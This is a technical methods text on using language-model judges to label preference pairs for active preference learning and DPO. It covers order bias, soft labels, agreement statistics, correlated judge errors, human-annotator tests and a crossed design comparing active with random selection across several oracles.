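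$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(d+b)+\sigma(d-b)\big],$$

which is above 0.5 whenever $d$ is positive, however large $b$ is. With $d=0.5$ and $b=1.5$, the oracle chooses A with probability 0.88 when A comes first and 0.27 when it comes second. The average is 0.575, so A wins. An oracle that returned only letters would most likely choose A in one order and B in the other, which leaves no label.

If only letters are available, the researcher can discard pairs that get conflicting answers in the two orders, or ask again. Discarding them would have removed more than half of the extra-small PaLM 2 model's labels. It can also distort a comparison between active and random selection, because a selection rule that favours close pairs may lose more labels than random selection. Both runs should end with the same number of usable labels, and the report should give the number of calls each needed.

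The averaged probability can also be useful in training. Lee and colleagues trained their reward model on it as a soft label, such as 60% for one summary and 40% for the other. Soft labels also work for DPO. If the oracle assigns an answer probability $p$ and the model's margin in favour of that answer is $m$, the push on the margin is $p-\sigma(m)$. At a margin of 2, an ordinary label against the model's preferred answer gives a push of −0.88, while a soft label that assigns that answer a 40% chance gives −0.48. Soft labels would therefore reduce the damage from an uncertain oracle on the large-margin pairs that APL selects, provided the oracle's probabilities reflect its real error rate.

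### Reasoning and worked examples

There is mixed evidence that asking an oracle to explain itself before choosing improves its labels. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, reasoning raised agreement by 1.2 to 1.4 points on all three tasks with the base prompt. With the detailed prompt, it raised agreement by 0.6 points on summaries, 0.2 on helpfulness and zero on harmlessness. A plausible reason is that detailed criteria and reasoning both direct the oracle to the same aspects of the answers, so adding one helps less when the other is already there.

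Sampling several explanations made the labels worse. When Lee and colleagues averaged the preferences from 16 explanations per order, agreement fell from 78.0% with a single explanation at temperature zero to 76.2% at a temperature of 0.3 and 72.8% at a temperature of 1. Using 4 explanations instead of 16 made almost no difference. Sampling at a higher temperature probably produced worse explanations, and averaging didn't make up for it.

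Melikidze and colleagues found that reasoning lowered their measure of agreement when Qwen3-235B scored answers separately. It also slowed labelling from 12,000 samples an hour to roughly 800. After reasoning, the model put all of its probability on a single digit for every aspect of both answers in 88% of pairs, so the probabilities gave no finer information than the digits themselves.

The studies used different models and formats, so these results don't directly conflict. PaLM 2 compared two summaries, while Qwen3-235B scored one answer at a time. Both studies also used general-purpose data, and reasoning may matter much more for labels that require checking a proof or code. A researcher should test reasoning on the task at hand and account for the slower labelling.

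Worked examples helped on harmlessness and hurt slightly on the other tasks. Two examples raised agreement on harmlessness from 69.4% to 72.1% with the base prompt. On summaries, eight examples with the detailed prompt lowered agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%. To check whether they had picked a poor example, Lee and colleagues tried ten random ones with the base prompt on summaries. The best of the ten only matched the result without any example.

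Examples can also change the criteria unintentionally. If the shorter answer wins in both examples, the oracle may favour shorter answers. Swapping in different examples is a good check, since the labels should stay the same if the examples only illustrate the stated criteria.

### Scores, probabilities and ties

An oracle that scores each answer separately isn't affected by the order of the answers, but it can give both the same score. Melikidze and colleagues use probability-weighted scores, which make such ties much rarer.

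Suppose the oracle gives one answer a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, and gives another a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4. The most likely digit is 5 for both, so they tie. The weighted scores are 4.6 and 4.9, so the second answer wins.

The weighting also removes the noise from drawing a digit at random. In Yagubyan's data, repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 on a ten-point scale, while the average gap between the two answers was only 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other. If the noise were normally distributed, scoring each answer once would rank a pair with these gaps in the same order as their average scores only 59% and 66% of the time, respectively. The order of the average scores may still be wrong by human standards.

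Melikidze and colleagues compared four ways of scoring on 60,829 pairs. Their main measure was the share of pairs in which the preferred answer received a higher score, so a tie counted as a failure. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives half credit for each tie, the average result of breaking ties at random. All figures are percentages.

| Scoring method | Preferred answer scored higher | Ties | With ties split evenly |
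|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted by probability | 76.70 | 0.0 | 76.7 |
| Written digit | 75.36 | 14.7 | 82.7 |
| Weighted, after reasoning | 73.54 | 11.3 | 79.2 |
| Written digit, after reasoning | 73.37 | 12.1 | 79.4 |

Weighted scoring without reasoning is the best method if ties count as failures and the worst if they count as half a success. Adding reasoning lowers the result for weighted scores when ties count as failures and raises it when they count as half. For written digits, reasoning lowers the result either way.

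The first two rows don't fit well with the idea that weighting only breaks ties. The wrong answer scored higher on about 10% of pairs with written digits and on 23% with weighted scores. If weighting had changed only the ties, it would have resolved just 1.3 of the 14.7 percentage points of ties correctly, or 9% of them, whereas random guessing would get half right. Either weighting also reversed many correct verdicts, or the two tests differed in some other way. Counting how often the two methods disagree on pairs without a tie would show which.

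It is also unclear whose preferences the test measures. Melikidze and colleagues call the data UltraFeedback, an existing preference dataset, but say the answers came from their own pool of 30 models. The figures therefore shouldn't be read as agreement with people.

Their other tests favour weighted scores, this time over taking the most probable digit. On RewardBench 2, the weighted method scored 0.744 against 0.698, and its advantage was clearest in the ties category. On AlpacaEval 2.0, it matched human choices 62.7% of the time against 60.4%, although its correlation with human annotations was slightly lower (0.67 against 0.70). If the human comparison also counts ties as failures, ties could account for the 2.3-point lead.

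Melikidze and colleagues tested the labels from each format but didn't train models on them, so their results don't show which format produces the better model. For DPO, the choice of format depends partly on how the researcher handles ties. A researcher who discards them should compare the formats on the remaining pairs and also count the lost labels. Written digits gave the right label for 88% of the untied pairs, but a batch of 128 would lose about 19 labels to ties. A researcher who needs a label for every pair can use the written digits first and break ties with the probabilities, after checking that the tie-breaks are better than chance.

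Whether the prompt allows ties can change the preference that is recorded. Yagubyan's prompts let the oracle answer "tie". On three questions, this was GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict, while GPT-4o-mini usually picked a winner. Forcing a choice would have produced a label from both models, but GPT-4.1-mini's label would have shown a preference it usually didn't express.

### Testing a prompt before an active run

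A small labelling experiment before training can reveal most of these problems. It should include both random pairs and pairs that the acquisition function selects, because a prompt that is stable on random pairs may be unstable on the selected ones.

1. **Fix the criteria.** Write down what makes an answer better, including what to do when criteria conflict and whether length matters. If the criteria change later, treat the result as a new experiment.
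2. **Write at least three paraphrases.** They should use the same criteria and ask for the same labels. Avoid reversing the question. In an earlier version of their benchmark, Bellibatlu and colleagues included a factuality template in which "yes" meant that the text contained errors. Correct answers then looked like contradictions, and every model appeared to change its mind at nearly the same rate. Someone who didn't write the paraphrases should check that they ask the same question.
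3. **Draw two samples of pairs.** Take 200 at random and 200 that the acquisition function selects. For APL's margin rule, the selected pairs have to come from the second round or later, since every margin is zero in the first.
4. **Label every pair in both orders with every paraphrase, and repeat each call.** With three paraphrases and 400 pairs this takes 4,800 calls. At the 2023 price that Lee and colleagues estimated for GPT-4, about 3 cents a call, it would cost around $140.
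5. **Count the changes separately.** Record how often the label changes on an identical call, after swapping the answers, and after changing the wording. Keep refusals and unreadable outputs apart from real verdicts, because a new wording can also change whether the oracle answers at all.
6. **Check the direction of the changes.** Count how often each paraphrase moves a label towards the longer answer, since errors that all favour one feature do the most damage.

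Test calls to the labelling model should have the same form as calls in the real run. When Bellibatlu and colleagues sent preference items to Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent tool in batches of fifty, its agreement with itself on identical prompts fell from 96.5% to 88.1%. The tool also hid the temperature setting, so batching may not be the only cause, but a test with one pair per call would have missed the problem.

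Suppose the wording changes 3% of labels in the random sample and 12% in the selected one, after subtracting the changes seen between identical calls. In a batch of 128, that is about 4 labels for random selection and 15 for active selection. With 200 pairs in each sample, a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The choice of wording could therefore affect the two runs unequally, but only training with more than one wording can show the effect on the selection gain.

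If the labels rarely change in both samples, one paraphrase is enough for the main run. If they change often, the researcher can average the oracle's probabilities over several paraphrases, which requires more calls, or look for a more stable oracle. Either way, the researcher has to finalize the prompt before comparing the selection rules. Otherwise, they could try several wordings and keep the one that happens to make active selection look best.

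## Checking labels against other oracles and against people

The cheapest way to check a batch of labels is to have a second oracle label the same pairs. If the two oracles usually agree, swapping one for the other would change few labels in that batch. But the labels may still be wrong, because models often make the same mistakes. Finding these shared mistakes requires labels from people, who often disagree about which answer is better.

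### What agreement can prove

Raw agreement is the percentage of pairs on which two oracles give the same label. Suppose every pair has one right label and each oracle gives it 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of pairs and both are wrong on 4%. Two wrong labels always match because a pair has only two possible labels, so the oracles agree on 68% of pairs.

If the two oracles agree on 90% of pairs instead, exactly one of them is wrong on each of the other 10%. They are equally accurate, so each is wrong alone on 5% of all pairs. Each is wrong on 20% in total, so they must both be wrong on the same 15%, which is three quarters of each oracle's errors.

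The same calculation for other accuracies shows how little 90% agreement reveals.

| Accuracy of each oracle | Agreement if errors are independent | Share of errors in common if they agree on 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.5% | 0% |
| 90% | 82% | 50% |
| 80% | 68% | 75% |
| 70% | 58% | 83% |

Comparing two sets of labels can't show which label is correct when they differ, but it does give a lower bound on error. At least one label is wrong wherever the two sets disagree, so their average error rate is at least half the disagreement rate. The same bound applies to labels from two paraphrases of a prompt.

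Researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each oracle uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. With the answers in random order, each oracle picks A about half the time, so $p_e$ is about 0.5 and kappa is about $2p_o - 1$. An agreement of 68% then gives a kappa of about 0.36, and 90% gives about 0.80.

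Kappa is more useful if the researcher records each label as "longer" or "shorter" instead of A or B. If two oracles each pick the longer answer on 80% of pairs, that shared preference alone would make them agree on 68% of pairs. This is the chance agreement, so an observed agreement of 68% gives a kappa of 0. Kappa can't show whether the preference is a bias, since the longer answer may be better on most of these pairs.

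### Evidence that models share errors

Models often agree with one another more than people do. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) had three doctoral students and six language models compare pairs of answers to 300 Chinese prompts. Any two students agreed on 77% to 80% of the pairs, and any two models agreed on 90% to 96%.

This could mean that the models share errors or that they are more accurate than any one student. A rough calculation suggests both. It assumes that each pair has one right label, that there are no ties, and that each student's errors are independent of those of the other students and the models. The students agree with each other on 78% of pairs on average, which implies that each is right about 88% of the time. The models agree with the students on 83% of pairs on average, which implies that a typical model is right about 94% of the time. Two such models with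 independent errors would agree on 88% of pairs, but these agree on 93%, which implies that they share about two fifths of their errors. The estimate is rough partly because the students could answer "Tie", while the models gave each answer numerical scores.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A newer and more accurate second oracle may therefore be a less independent check on the first oracle's labels.

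When two oracles both mislabel a preference pair, their labels always match, so it matters how often they are wrong on the same pair. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for nine models from seven families. On 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with known correct labels, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.44, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means identical errors. On three language inference tasks, it averaged between 0.33 and 0.39.

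Some of this correlation arises because certain items are hard for every model. Kohli estimated how much by comparing the panel with simulated judges that had the same error rates at each level of difficulty but voted independently. On the main inference task, the real panel's majority vote was 22 points less accurate than the simulated panel's, and difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the shortfall. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item, so the measure may miss items that are hard only for models.

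### How much a panel adds

A panel of oracles labels each pair by majority vote or by averaging scores. To see how much information it contains, treat each oracle's error on a pair as a variable with variance $v$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two of them. The variance of the average error of $n$ oracles is $v\,(1+(n-1)\rho)/n$. Independent oracles would give $v/n$, so the panel is worth

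$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. For nine judges with a correlation of 0.44, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 1.99, or about two votes. Three judges are already worth 1.6, and no number of judges can exceed 1/0.44, or about 2.3. The formula describes the variance of the average error, so it doesn't mean that the panel is exactly as accurate as two independent judges.

A panel can still be useful. If three oracles are each right on 80% of pairs and make independent errors, their majority vote is right on 90%. If instead all three make the same error on 15% of pairs and err independently on the rest, with each still right on 80% overall, the majority vote is right on only 84%. Voting removes most of the independent errors but none of the shared ones, such as those caused by a length bias that all three oracles have.

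The evidence in favour of panels is mixed. Kohli describes an earlier study in which panels of smaller, varied models beat single large judges on six datasets. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) found that the best single judge explained 35% of the variation in preference scores, the average of ten judges explained 50%, and a trained combination of the ten explained 58%. But each judge scored a different quality, such as truthfulness or clarity, so part of the benefit probably came from covering more criteria. The "human" scores were produced by a language model playing 14 characters, so the result is weak evidence about real people.

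In Kohli's own preference test, the nine-judge panel was right on 92.7% of pairs and the best single judge on 95.5%. A panel of nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached 99.5%, and more elaborate voting schemes closed little of that gap. However, identifying the best judge requires correct labels, and a researcher who has none may reasonably use a panel rather than guess which judge is best.

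Choosing models from different companies somewhat reduces the correlation between their errors. On the preference pairs, the error correlation was 0.11 higher within a model family than between families. On the main inference task the difference was only 0.05, and each of the three most similar pairs consisted of models from different companies.

A panel's disagreements also show where human labels are most useful. On the main inference task, all nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and their label was correct for 91% of those. On the rest, the majority label was correct only 63% of the time. People should still check some of the unanimous labels, because 9% were wrong and comparing the models' labels would not have revealed those errors.

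### Testing an oracle against several people

How often an oracle matches human labels is hard to interpret without knowing how often another person would match them. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this comparison into a test with a yes-or-no result.

1. At least three people label a random sample of 50 to 100 pairs, and the oracle labels the same pairs.
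2. The researcher sets one person aside. On each pair, the oracle's score is the share of the remaining people who chose the same answer as the oracle. The person set aside gets a score in the same way.
3. The researcher counts the pairs on which the oracle scores at least as well as the person, and those on which the person scores at least as well as the oracle. Equal scores count for both.
4. A statistical test checks whether the oracle's share of pairs exceeds the person's share minus a margin. The margin rewards the oracle for being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 when the people are crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts.
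5. The researcher repeats steps 2 to 4 for every person and corrects for the number of tests. The oracle passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

For example, suppose two people choose A, a third chooses B and the oracle chooses A. If we set aside the third person, the oracle matches both of the others and the third person matches neither, so the oracle does better. If we set aside either of the first two, the oracle and that person each match one of the remaining two, so they tie and the pair counts for both.

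The test assumes that the pairs are a random sample of those the oracle will label and that the group's opinion is a fair substitute for the truth. Passing means the oracle is about as good as one more person from the same group. If those people are often wrong, an oracle that is often wrong can still pass.

A failed test is also hard to interpret when people disagree. In a dataset of expert comparisons between two conversations, GPT-4o matched the majority on 68% of items, while the experts agreed with one another on 66%. Averaged over the experts, GPT-4o scored at least as well as the expert left out of the comparison group on 77% of items. But it and the other five models all failed the test. The dataset had only 120 items with about two expert labels each, so the comparison group was usually one person, and a test against one inconsistent person has little power.

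Many preference datasets come from large pools of people who each label a few pairs, so there is no fixed group of annotators to set aside one by one. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this case that uses Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa that can handle more than two annotators.

1. Draw a random sample of pairs with replacement, and draw three human labels for each pair.
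2. Calculate alpha for these labels.
3. Replace one randomly chosen human label per pair with the oracle's label, and calculate alpha again.
4. Repeat this a few hundred times. The oracle passes if, in at least 95% of the repetitions, alpha falls by less than a tenth of the human disagreement, which is 1 minus alpha.

If people have an alpha of 0.4, for example, the largest acceptable drop is 0.06. In simulations with 100 items and four possible labels, the test passed 88% of the models that were more accurate than the people and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. Two-option tasks need more items, so 100 preference pairs may be too few.

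Omar and colleagues tested 18 recent models on 20 datasets. With one standard prompt type, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. With each model's best prompt type, they passed in 95, though some probably passed by luck because this took the best of up to five attempts. The outcome depended mainly on the dataset. In a dataset of preferences between text answers, replacing one human label with Gemini 3.1 Pro's raised alpha from 0.28 to 0.33, while using Qwen3 8B's label instead lowered it to 0.19.

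Omar and colleagues advise against relying on the test when human alpha is below 0.2. With two balanced options, an alpha of 0.2 means that two people agree on about 60% of pairs. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs, such as images or speech, fell below this level. The test also can't detect an error that the oracle shares with the people, such as favouring confident but false answers.

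### Correcting averages with a small human sample

Even a fairly accurate oracle can lead to a wrong conclusion. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and several prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, first with human labels and then with model labels. One such hypothesis was that one party's manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than another's.

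Risk here is the average of two rates: how often the model labels showed an effect that the human labels didn't, and how often they missed or reversed an effect that the human labels did show. This risk was 31% for the strongest models and about 50% for the smallest. It was highest near the threshold of statistical significance, where up to about 70% of conclusions were wrong.

Prompt wording explained less than 1% of the variation in risk. But a dishonest researcher could still have produced a false effect for 94% of the hypotheses with no real effect by choosing among the models and prompts, since only one combination had to give the desired result.

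Baumann and colleagues compared label frequencies, not trained models, so their percentages don't apply directly to active preference fine-tuning. But the selection gains in the APL study were often only two or three standard errors from zero, where a change of labels most easily changes the conclusion.

Human labels for part of the data can correct such estimates. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) present a method for doing this, design-based supervised learning, in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*.

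1. The oracle labels every pair in the pool.
2. The researcher gives every pair a known chance $\pi_i$ of receiving a human label, always above zero, and draws the human sample accordingly.
3. A small statistical model learns to predict the human label from the oracle's label and other features, such as the difference in length. It never predicts a pair that it learned from.
4. Each pair gets a corrected value
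$$\tilde y_i = \hat g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(y_i - \hat g_i),$$
where $\hat g_i$ is the prediction, $y_i$ is the human label, and $R_i$ is 1 if a person labelled the pair and 0 otherwise.
5. The researcher uses the corrected values in the final analysis.

Dividing by $\pi_i$ lets each human-labelled pair represent the similar pairs that nobody labelled. On average, the correction removes the oracle's bias, however large it is. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in the same year, uses a similar idea. For a simple random sample, its basic form takes the average of the model's labels over the whole pool and adds the average difference between human and model labels in the sample.

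In an invented example, an oracle prefers the longer answer on 70% of 10,000 pairs. People label 200 random pairs and prefer the longer answer on 60% of them, while the oracle prefers it on 72% of the same pairs. Subtracting this 12-point difference from the oracle's 70% gives a corrected estimate of 58% for the pool. If the oracle and the people disagree on 20% of the sample, the standard error is about 3.1 points, compared with 3.5 points for the 200 human labels alone. Adding 10,000 oracle labels improves the estimate about as much as adding 50 human labels would.

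Baumann and colleagues also found that the corrections, while bringing false positives down to the intended rate, increased missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels alone gave false positives about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% for uncorrected mixtures of human and model labels.

These methods require the human labels to be right and the whole pool to be available for sampling. An active loop generates new answers every round, so a correction estimated from human labels in round two may not hold in round five. The methods also correct averages, not individual labels. In principle, DPO could train on the corrected values, because its loss for a pair is linear in the label. But if a pair had a 10% chance of being sampled for human labelling, and the oracle predicted 0.8 where the human label was 0, its corrected value would be −7.2. A few such values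 could dominate a batch of 128. The corrections are better suited to estimating how often the oracle errs or in which direction.

### When people disagree

The calculations so far assume that one answer in each pair is better. But people may disagree because someone was careless, because the instructions were vague, or because they value different things. More labels per pair reduce the effect of carelessness, and clearer criteria reduce disagreement caused by vague instructions. Neither produces a single right label when people weigh the criteria differently.

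*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) examined conflicts between principles in two datasets of human preferences about safety. GPT-4o judged which answer in each pair better followed each of 21 principles. In 15% to 20% of pairs, at least two principles favoured different answers, so any label had to put one principle above another. In other pairs, all the principles that favoured an answer favoured the same one, but human annotators chose the other answer 29% of the time in one dataset and 14% in the other. Those labels may be mistakes, GPT-4o may have misjudged a principle, or the annotators may have cared about something that wasn't on the list.

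Disagreement among people also limits how well an oracle can match individuals. Suppose everyone agrees on half of the pairs and opinion splits 60 to 40 on the other half. An oracle that always gives the majority's answer matches a randomly chosen person on 80% of pairs, while two randomly chosen people match each other on 76%. No single label per pair could do better than the oracle's, so its 20% mismatch isn't an error rate. An oracle can therefore match people more often than they match one another without knowing anything they don't.

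When people disagree about a pair, a soft label can preserve the split for training that an ordinary label would hide. The oracle's probability is suitable as the soft label only if it resembles the split among people. Checking this takes several human labels per pair, because a majority label doesn't record how large the majority was.

An average can also hide a group whose preferences the oracle doesn't follow. Omar and colleagues tested models on a dataset about the safety of conversations, whose annotators fall into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models, each with its best prompt, passed when all annotators were pooled. Only Gemma 3 12B also passed within every group, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators. A researcher who wants to represent several groups needs enough labels from each to test them separately, and has to decide whose preference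 the training label will follow when the groups differ.

### Checking the pairs that train the model

A human check on random pairs can miss most of the errors in an active run. In APL's summarisation task, each round draws 2,048 prompts and selects 128 pairs for labelling. If the oracle is wrong on 40% of the selected pairs and 8% of the others, its error rate over the whole pool is 10%, because only a sixteenth of the pairs are selected. A random sample of 100 pairs would contain about six selected ones and give an estimate near 10%. That estimate is right for a run that picks pairs at random, but 40% of the labels in the active run are wrong.

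Checking only selected pairs leaves the error rate in the random run unknown. The selection gain compares the two runs, so the researcher needs an estimate for each. A simple design is to draw 100 of the 128 selected pairs and 100 of the remaining 1,920 at random. The first sample estimates the error rate in the active batch. Both samples together estimate the rate in the whole pool, with each pair weighted by the number of pairs it represents, which is 1.28 for a selected pair and 19.2 for any other. Random draws give every pair the required known, nonzero chance of being checked, which picking pairs by hand because their labels look doubtful does not.

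Baumann and colleagues tested a sampling method with a similar problem. It directs human labels to items that a statistical model predicts the oracle will get wrong, but mixes in 10% uniform sampling for stability. The uniform sampling also gives every item some chance of a human label, including items the oracle labels wrongly with high confidence.

Three people should label each sampled pair using the same criteria as the oracle, without seeing its label or knowing whether the acquisition function selected the pair. At the crowdworker price that Dubois and colleagues reported, the 600 labels would cost about $180. If each person is right 88% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of three is right on 96% of pairs, so even a perfect oracle would appear wrong on about 4%. The check should cover at least one early and one late round, because the selected pairs change as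 the model learns.

Samples of this size can reveal only large differences. They would clearly show a difference between error rates of 10% and 40%, but reliably telling 10% from 15% takes about 700 pairs in each sample. The researcher should also count how many errors favour the longer answer.

Suppose the oracle matches individual people on 80% of the random pairs but only 62% of the selected ones. How often people agree with each other in each sample helps to explain the difference. If two people also agree much less often on the selected pairs, the acquisition function is probably choosing contested or difficult pairs, and another oracle may do no better. If people agree equally often in both samples, the oracle has a specific weakness on the selected pairs, and replacing it or changing its prompt may help.

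## Repeating the active-versus-random comparison with several oracles

To test whether a selection gain holds across oracles, a researcher has to train with both active and random selection under each one. Oh and colleagues did this with six oracles. Their version of APL never reliably beat random selection, and in a third of the comparisons it did reliably worse, by a margin that depended on the oracle.

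### Relabelling saved pairs or rerunning the loop

Relabelling the pairs from a finished run and training on them again tests a second oracle with less compute than rerunning the full loop, but a full rerun also changes the answers and the selected pairs.

Doing both separates the two effects. Let $G_{AB}$ be the selection gain when oracle A labels the pairs during the loop and oracle B relabels them for the final training. Replacing A with B throughout then changes the gain by

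$$G_{BB} - G_{AA} = (G_{AB} - G_{AA}) + (G_{BB} - G_{AB}).$$

The term $G_{AB} - G_{AA}$ is the effect of new labels on the old pairs, and $G_{BB} - G_{AB}$ is the effect of new pairs. Suppose the gain is 6 points under A, 2 points after relabelling with B, and 5 points after a full rerun with B. Relabelling alone would make the gain look fragile, although most of it returns once B's labels also guide the selection. Relabelling can also make the gain look more robust than it is, if the two oracles agree on nearly all the saved pairs but a few early differences lead the new loop to pairs that B labels badly.

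The random control must be rerun with oracle B too. In APL, a random run under B also contains different answers from the second round on, so the old random run is no longer a fair comparison. With a fixed pool of answers, as in ActiveUltraFeedback, the random pairs stay the same and need only new labels.

Choosing different pairs can also expose mistakes that cancel out under random selection. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, give a formula for this. Let $\delta(z)$ be the oracle's probability of preferring the first answer in pair $z$ minus the probability among people, and let $X(z)$ be the difference between the two answers' features, such as their length. If the average of $\delta(z)X(z)$ is not zero, the oracle's labels push the fitted reward away from human preferences. Active selection changes that average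 by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\omega(z)-1)\,\delta(z)\,X(z)\big],$$

where $\omega(z)$ is how many times more often active selection picks the pair than random selection does, and the expectation is over random draws.

For example, suppose the first answer is always one unit longer, so $X = 1$. The oracle overrates long answers by 10 percentage points on factual questions and underrates them by 10 points on creative ones. These errors cancel if half of the random pairs are factual, but if active selection picks 80% factual pairs, a bias of $0.8 \times 0.1 - 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.06$ towards longer answers remains. Another oracle with the same overall accuracy but without this pattern of errors would leave no such bias, so the two oracles could produce different gains from active selection.

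### The crossed design

A crossed design tests every oracle with both active and random selection, using the same seeds, label budget and training settings for every combination.

| Factor | A reasonable minimum | New training runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection method | Random selection and one active rule | Yes |
| Oracle | Two that tend to make different mistakes, such as a prompted model and a reward model | Yes |
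| Labelling prompt | Two paraphrases with the same criteria | Yes |
| Seed | The same set in every combination | Yes |
| Evaluation judge | Two, both applied to every run | No |

Changing the evaluation judge requires no new training, because each judge can score saved answers. Each combination of the other factors needs its own training run. Three prompted oracles with three prompts each, plus one reward model, make ten labelling set-ups. With two selection methods and five seeds, that is 100 runs. Testing the extra prompt paraphrases on only one oracle reduces the total to 60, but doesn't show whether the other oracles are equally sensitive to wording.

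The number of seeds depends on how much results vary between them. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the win rate between runs that differ only in their seed, and let $n$ be the number of seeds per combination. A selection gain compares two averages and has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. The difference between the gains under two oracles involves four averages, so its standard error is $2\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. To detect a true difference of $\Delta$ with 80% probability in a test at the 5% level, one needs about

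$$n \approx \frac{31.4\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

seeds. The table gives the result for a difference of 0.05 in win rate.

| Standard deviation between seeds | Seeds per combination | Training runs for two oracles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.03 | 12 | 48 |
| 0.05 | 32 | 128 |
| 0.10 | 126 | 504 |

The formula slightly underestimates the number of seeds needed when samples are very small, so three or four seeds would be safer in the first row. All of these values are realistic, since the standard deviation ranged from 0.001 to 0.387 in the experiments by Oh and colleagues.

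Sharing seeds between combinations can reduce the number of runs needed. If each seed fixes the prompts and the starting answers, some of the random variation affects the active and random runs equally and cancels when their results are subtracted. A correlation of 0.5 between matched runs would halve the number of seeds needed. Researchers have to publish the result of every run for others to make use of this correlation, because it can't be calculated from averages and standard deviations alone.

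Extra seeds can't replace extra oracles. Suppose the true selection gain varies between plausible oracles with a standard deviation of $\tau$. The average gain over $m$ oracles then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{mn}}.$$

With $\tau = 0.05$ and $\sigma = 0.02$, one oracle with 3 seeds gives a standard error of 0.053. Using 30 seeds lowers it only to 0.050, while using five oracles with 3 seeds each lowers it to 0.024 with half as many training runs. The calculation treats the oracles as a random sample of those a researcher might use. Models share many errors, so an estimate of $\tau$ from similar models would be too low.

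### Six oracles on three tasks

Oh and colleagues compared random selection with an APL-style rule in a loop where the current model writes several answers to each prompt. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, after fine-tuning each on the preferred answers for its task. The tasks were harmless dialogue, helpful dialogue and general instructions from the UltraFeedback dataset. Each run made 625 updates on batches of 64 pairs and used each pair four times, which implies about 10,000 labels. They measured the win rate against the model before DPO and repeated everything with three seeds.

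Three of the oracles were reward models. The researchers chose a small DeBERTa model as a weak oracle, Beaver-7B as a safety-related one and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B as a strong one. The other three were OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5, with minimal reasoning. Not every oracle labelled every task. The table gives APL's gain over random selection for the three smaller models, with standard errors calculated from the published standard deviations.

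| Task | Oracle | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Beaver | +0.012 ± 0.081 | +0.003 ± 0.045 | +0.210 ± 0.164 |
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | +0.228 ± 0.223 | −0.012 ± 0.011 | +0.185 ± 0.186 |
| Harmlessness | Skywork | −0.044 ± 0.021 | +0.006 ± 0.021 | −0.009 ± 0.018 |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | −0.070 ± 0.034 | −0.187 ± 0.009 | −0.034 ± 0.022 |
| Helpfulness | DeBERTa | −0.046 ± 0.015 | −0.013 ± 0.012 | −0.113 ± 0.032 |
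| Helpfulness | Skywork | −0.205 ± 0.019 | +0.020 ± 0.015 | −0.016 ± 0.047 |
| UltraFeedback | DeBERTa | −0.368 ± 0.197 | −0.112 ± 0.034 | −0.152 ± 0.021 |
| UltraFeedback | Skywork | +0.075 ± 0.149 | +0.189 ± 0.135 | +0.030 ± 0.063 |

For Qwen2.5-7B on UltraFeedback, APL's win rate was lower than random selection's by 0.043 ± 0.011 with GPT-5-nano, 0.065 ± 0.018 with GPT-5-mini and 0.057 ± 0.005 with the standard GPT-5. APL's win rates were 0.491, 0.516 and 0.490, so training on the pairs it selected hardly improved on the starting model. Random selection's win rates ranged from 0.534 to 0.581.

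Oh and colleagues summarise their results as a negligible improvement in win rate, which supports their advice against using this rule but understates how badly it did. Of the 27 differences between APL and random selection, 10 favour APL, none by more than 1.4 standard errors. With three runs per method, a difference must exceed about 2.8 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. Nine do, and all nine favour random selection. Chance alone would produce one or two such results among 27, equally likely to favour either method.

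The length of APL's cycles is a smaller objection. Each cycle takes 20.2 times as long as one with random selection, but at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour for the Nvidia H200 processor, the extra time costs about 14 cents, less than half the price of one crowdworker comparison. If APL's selection rule improved the model, this extra cost would be easy to justify when people supply the labels.

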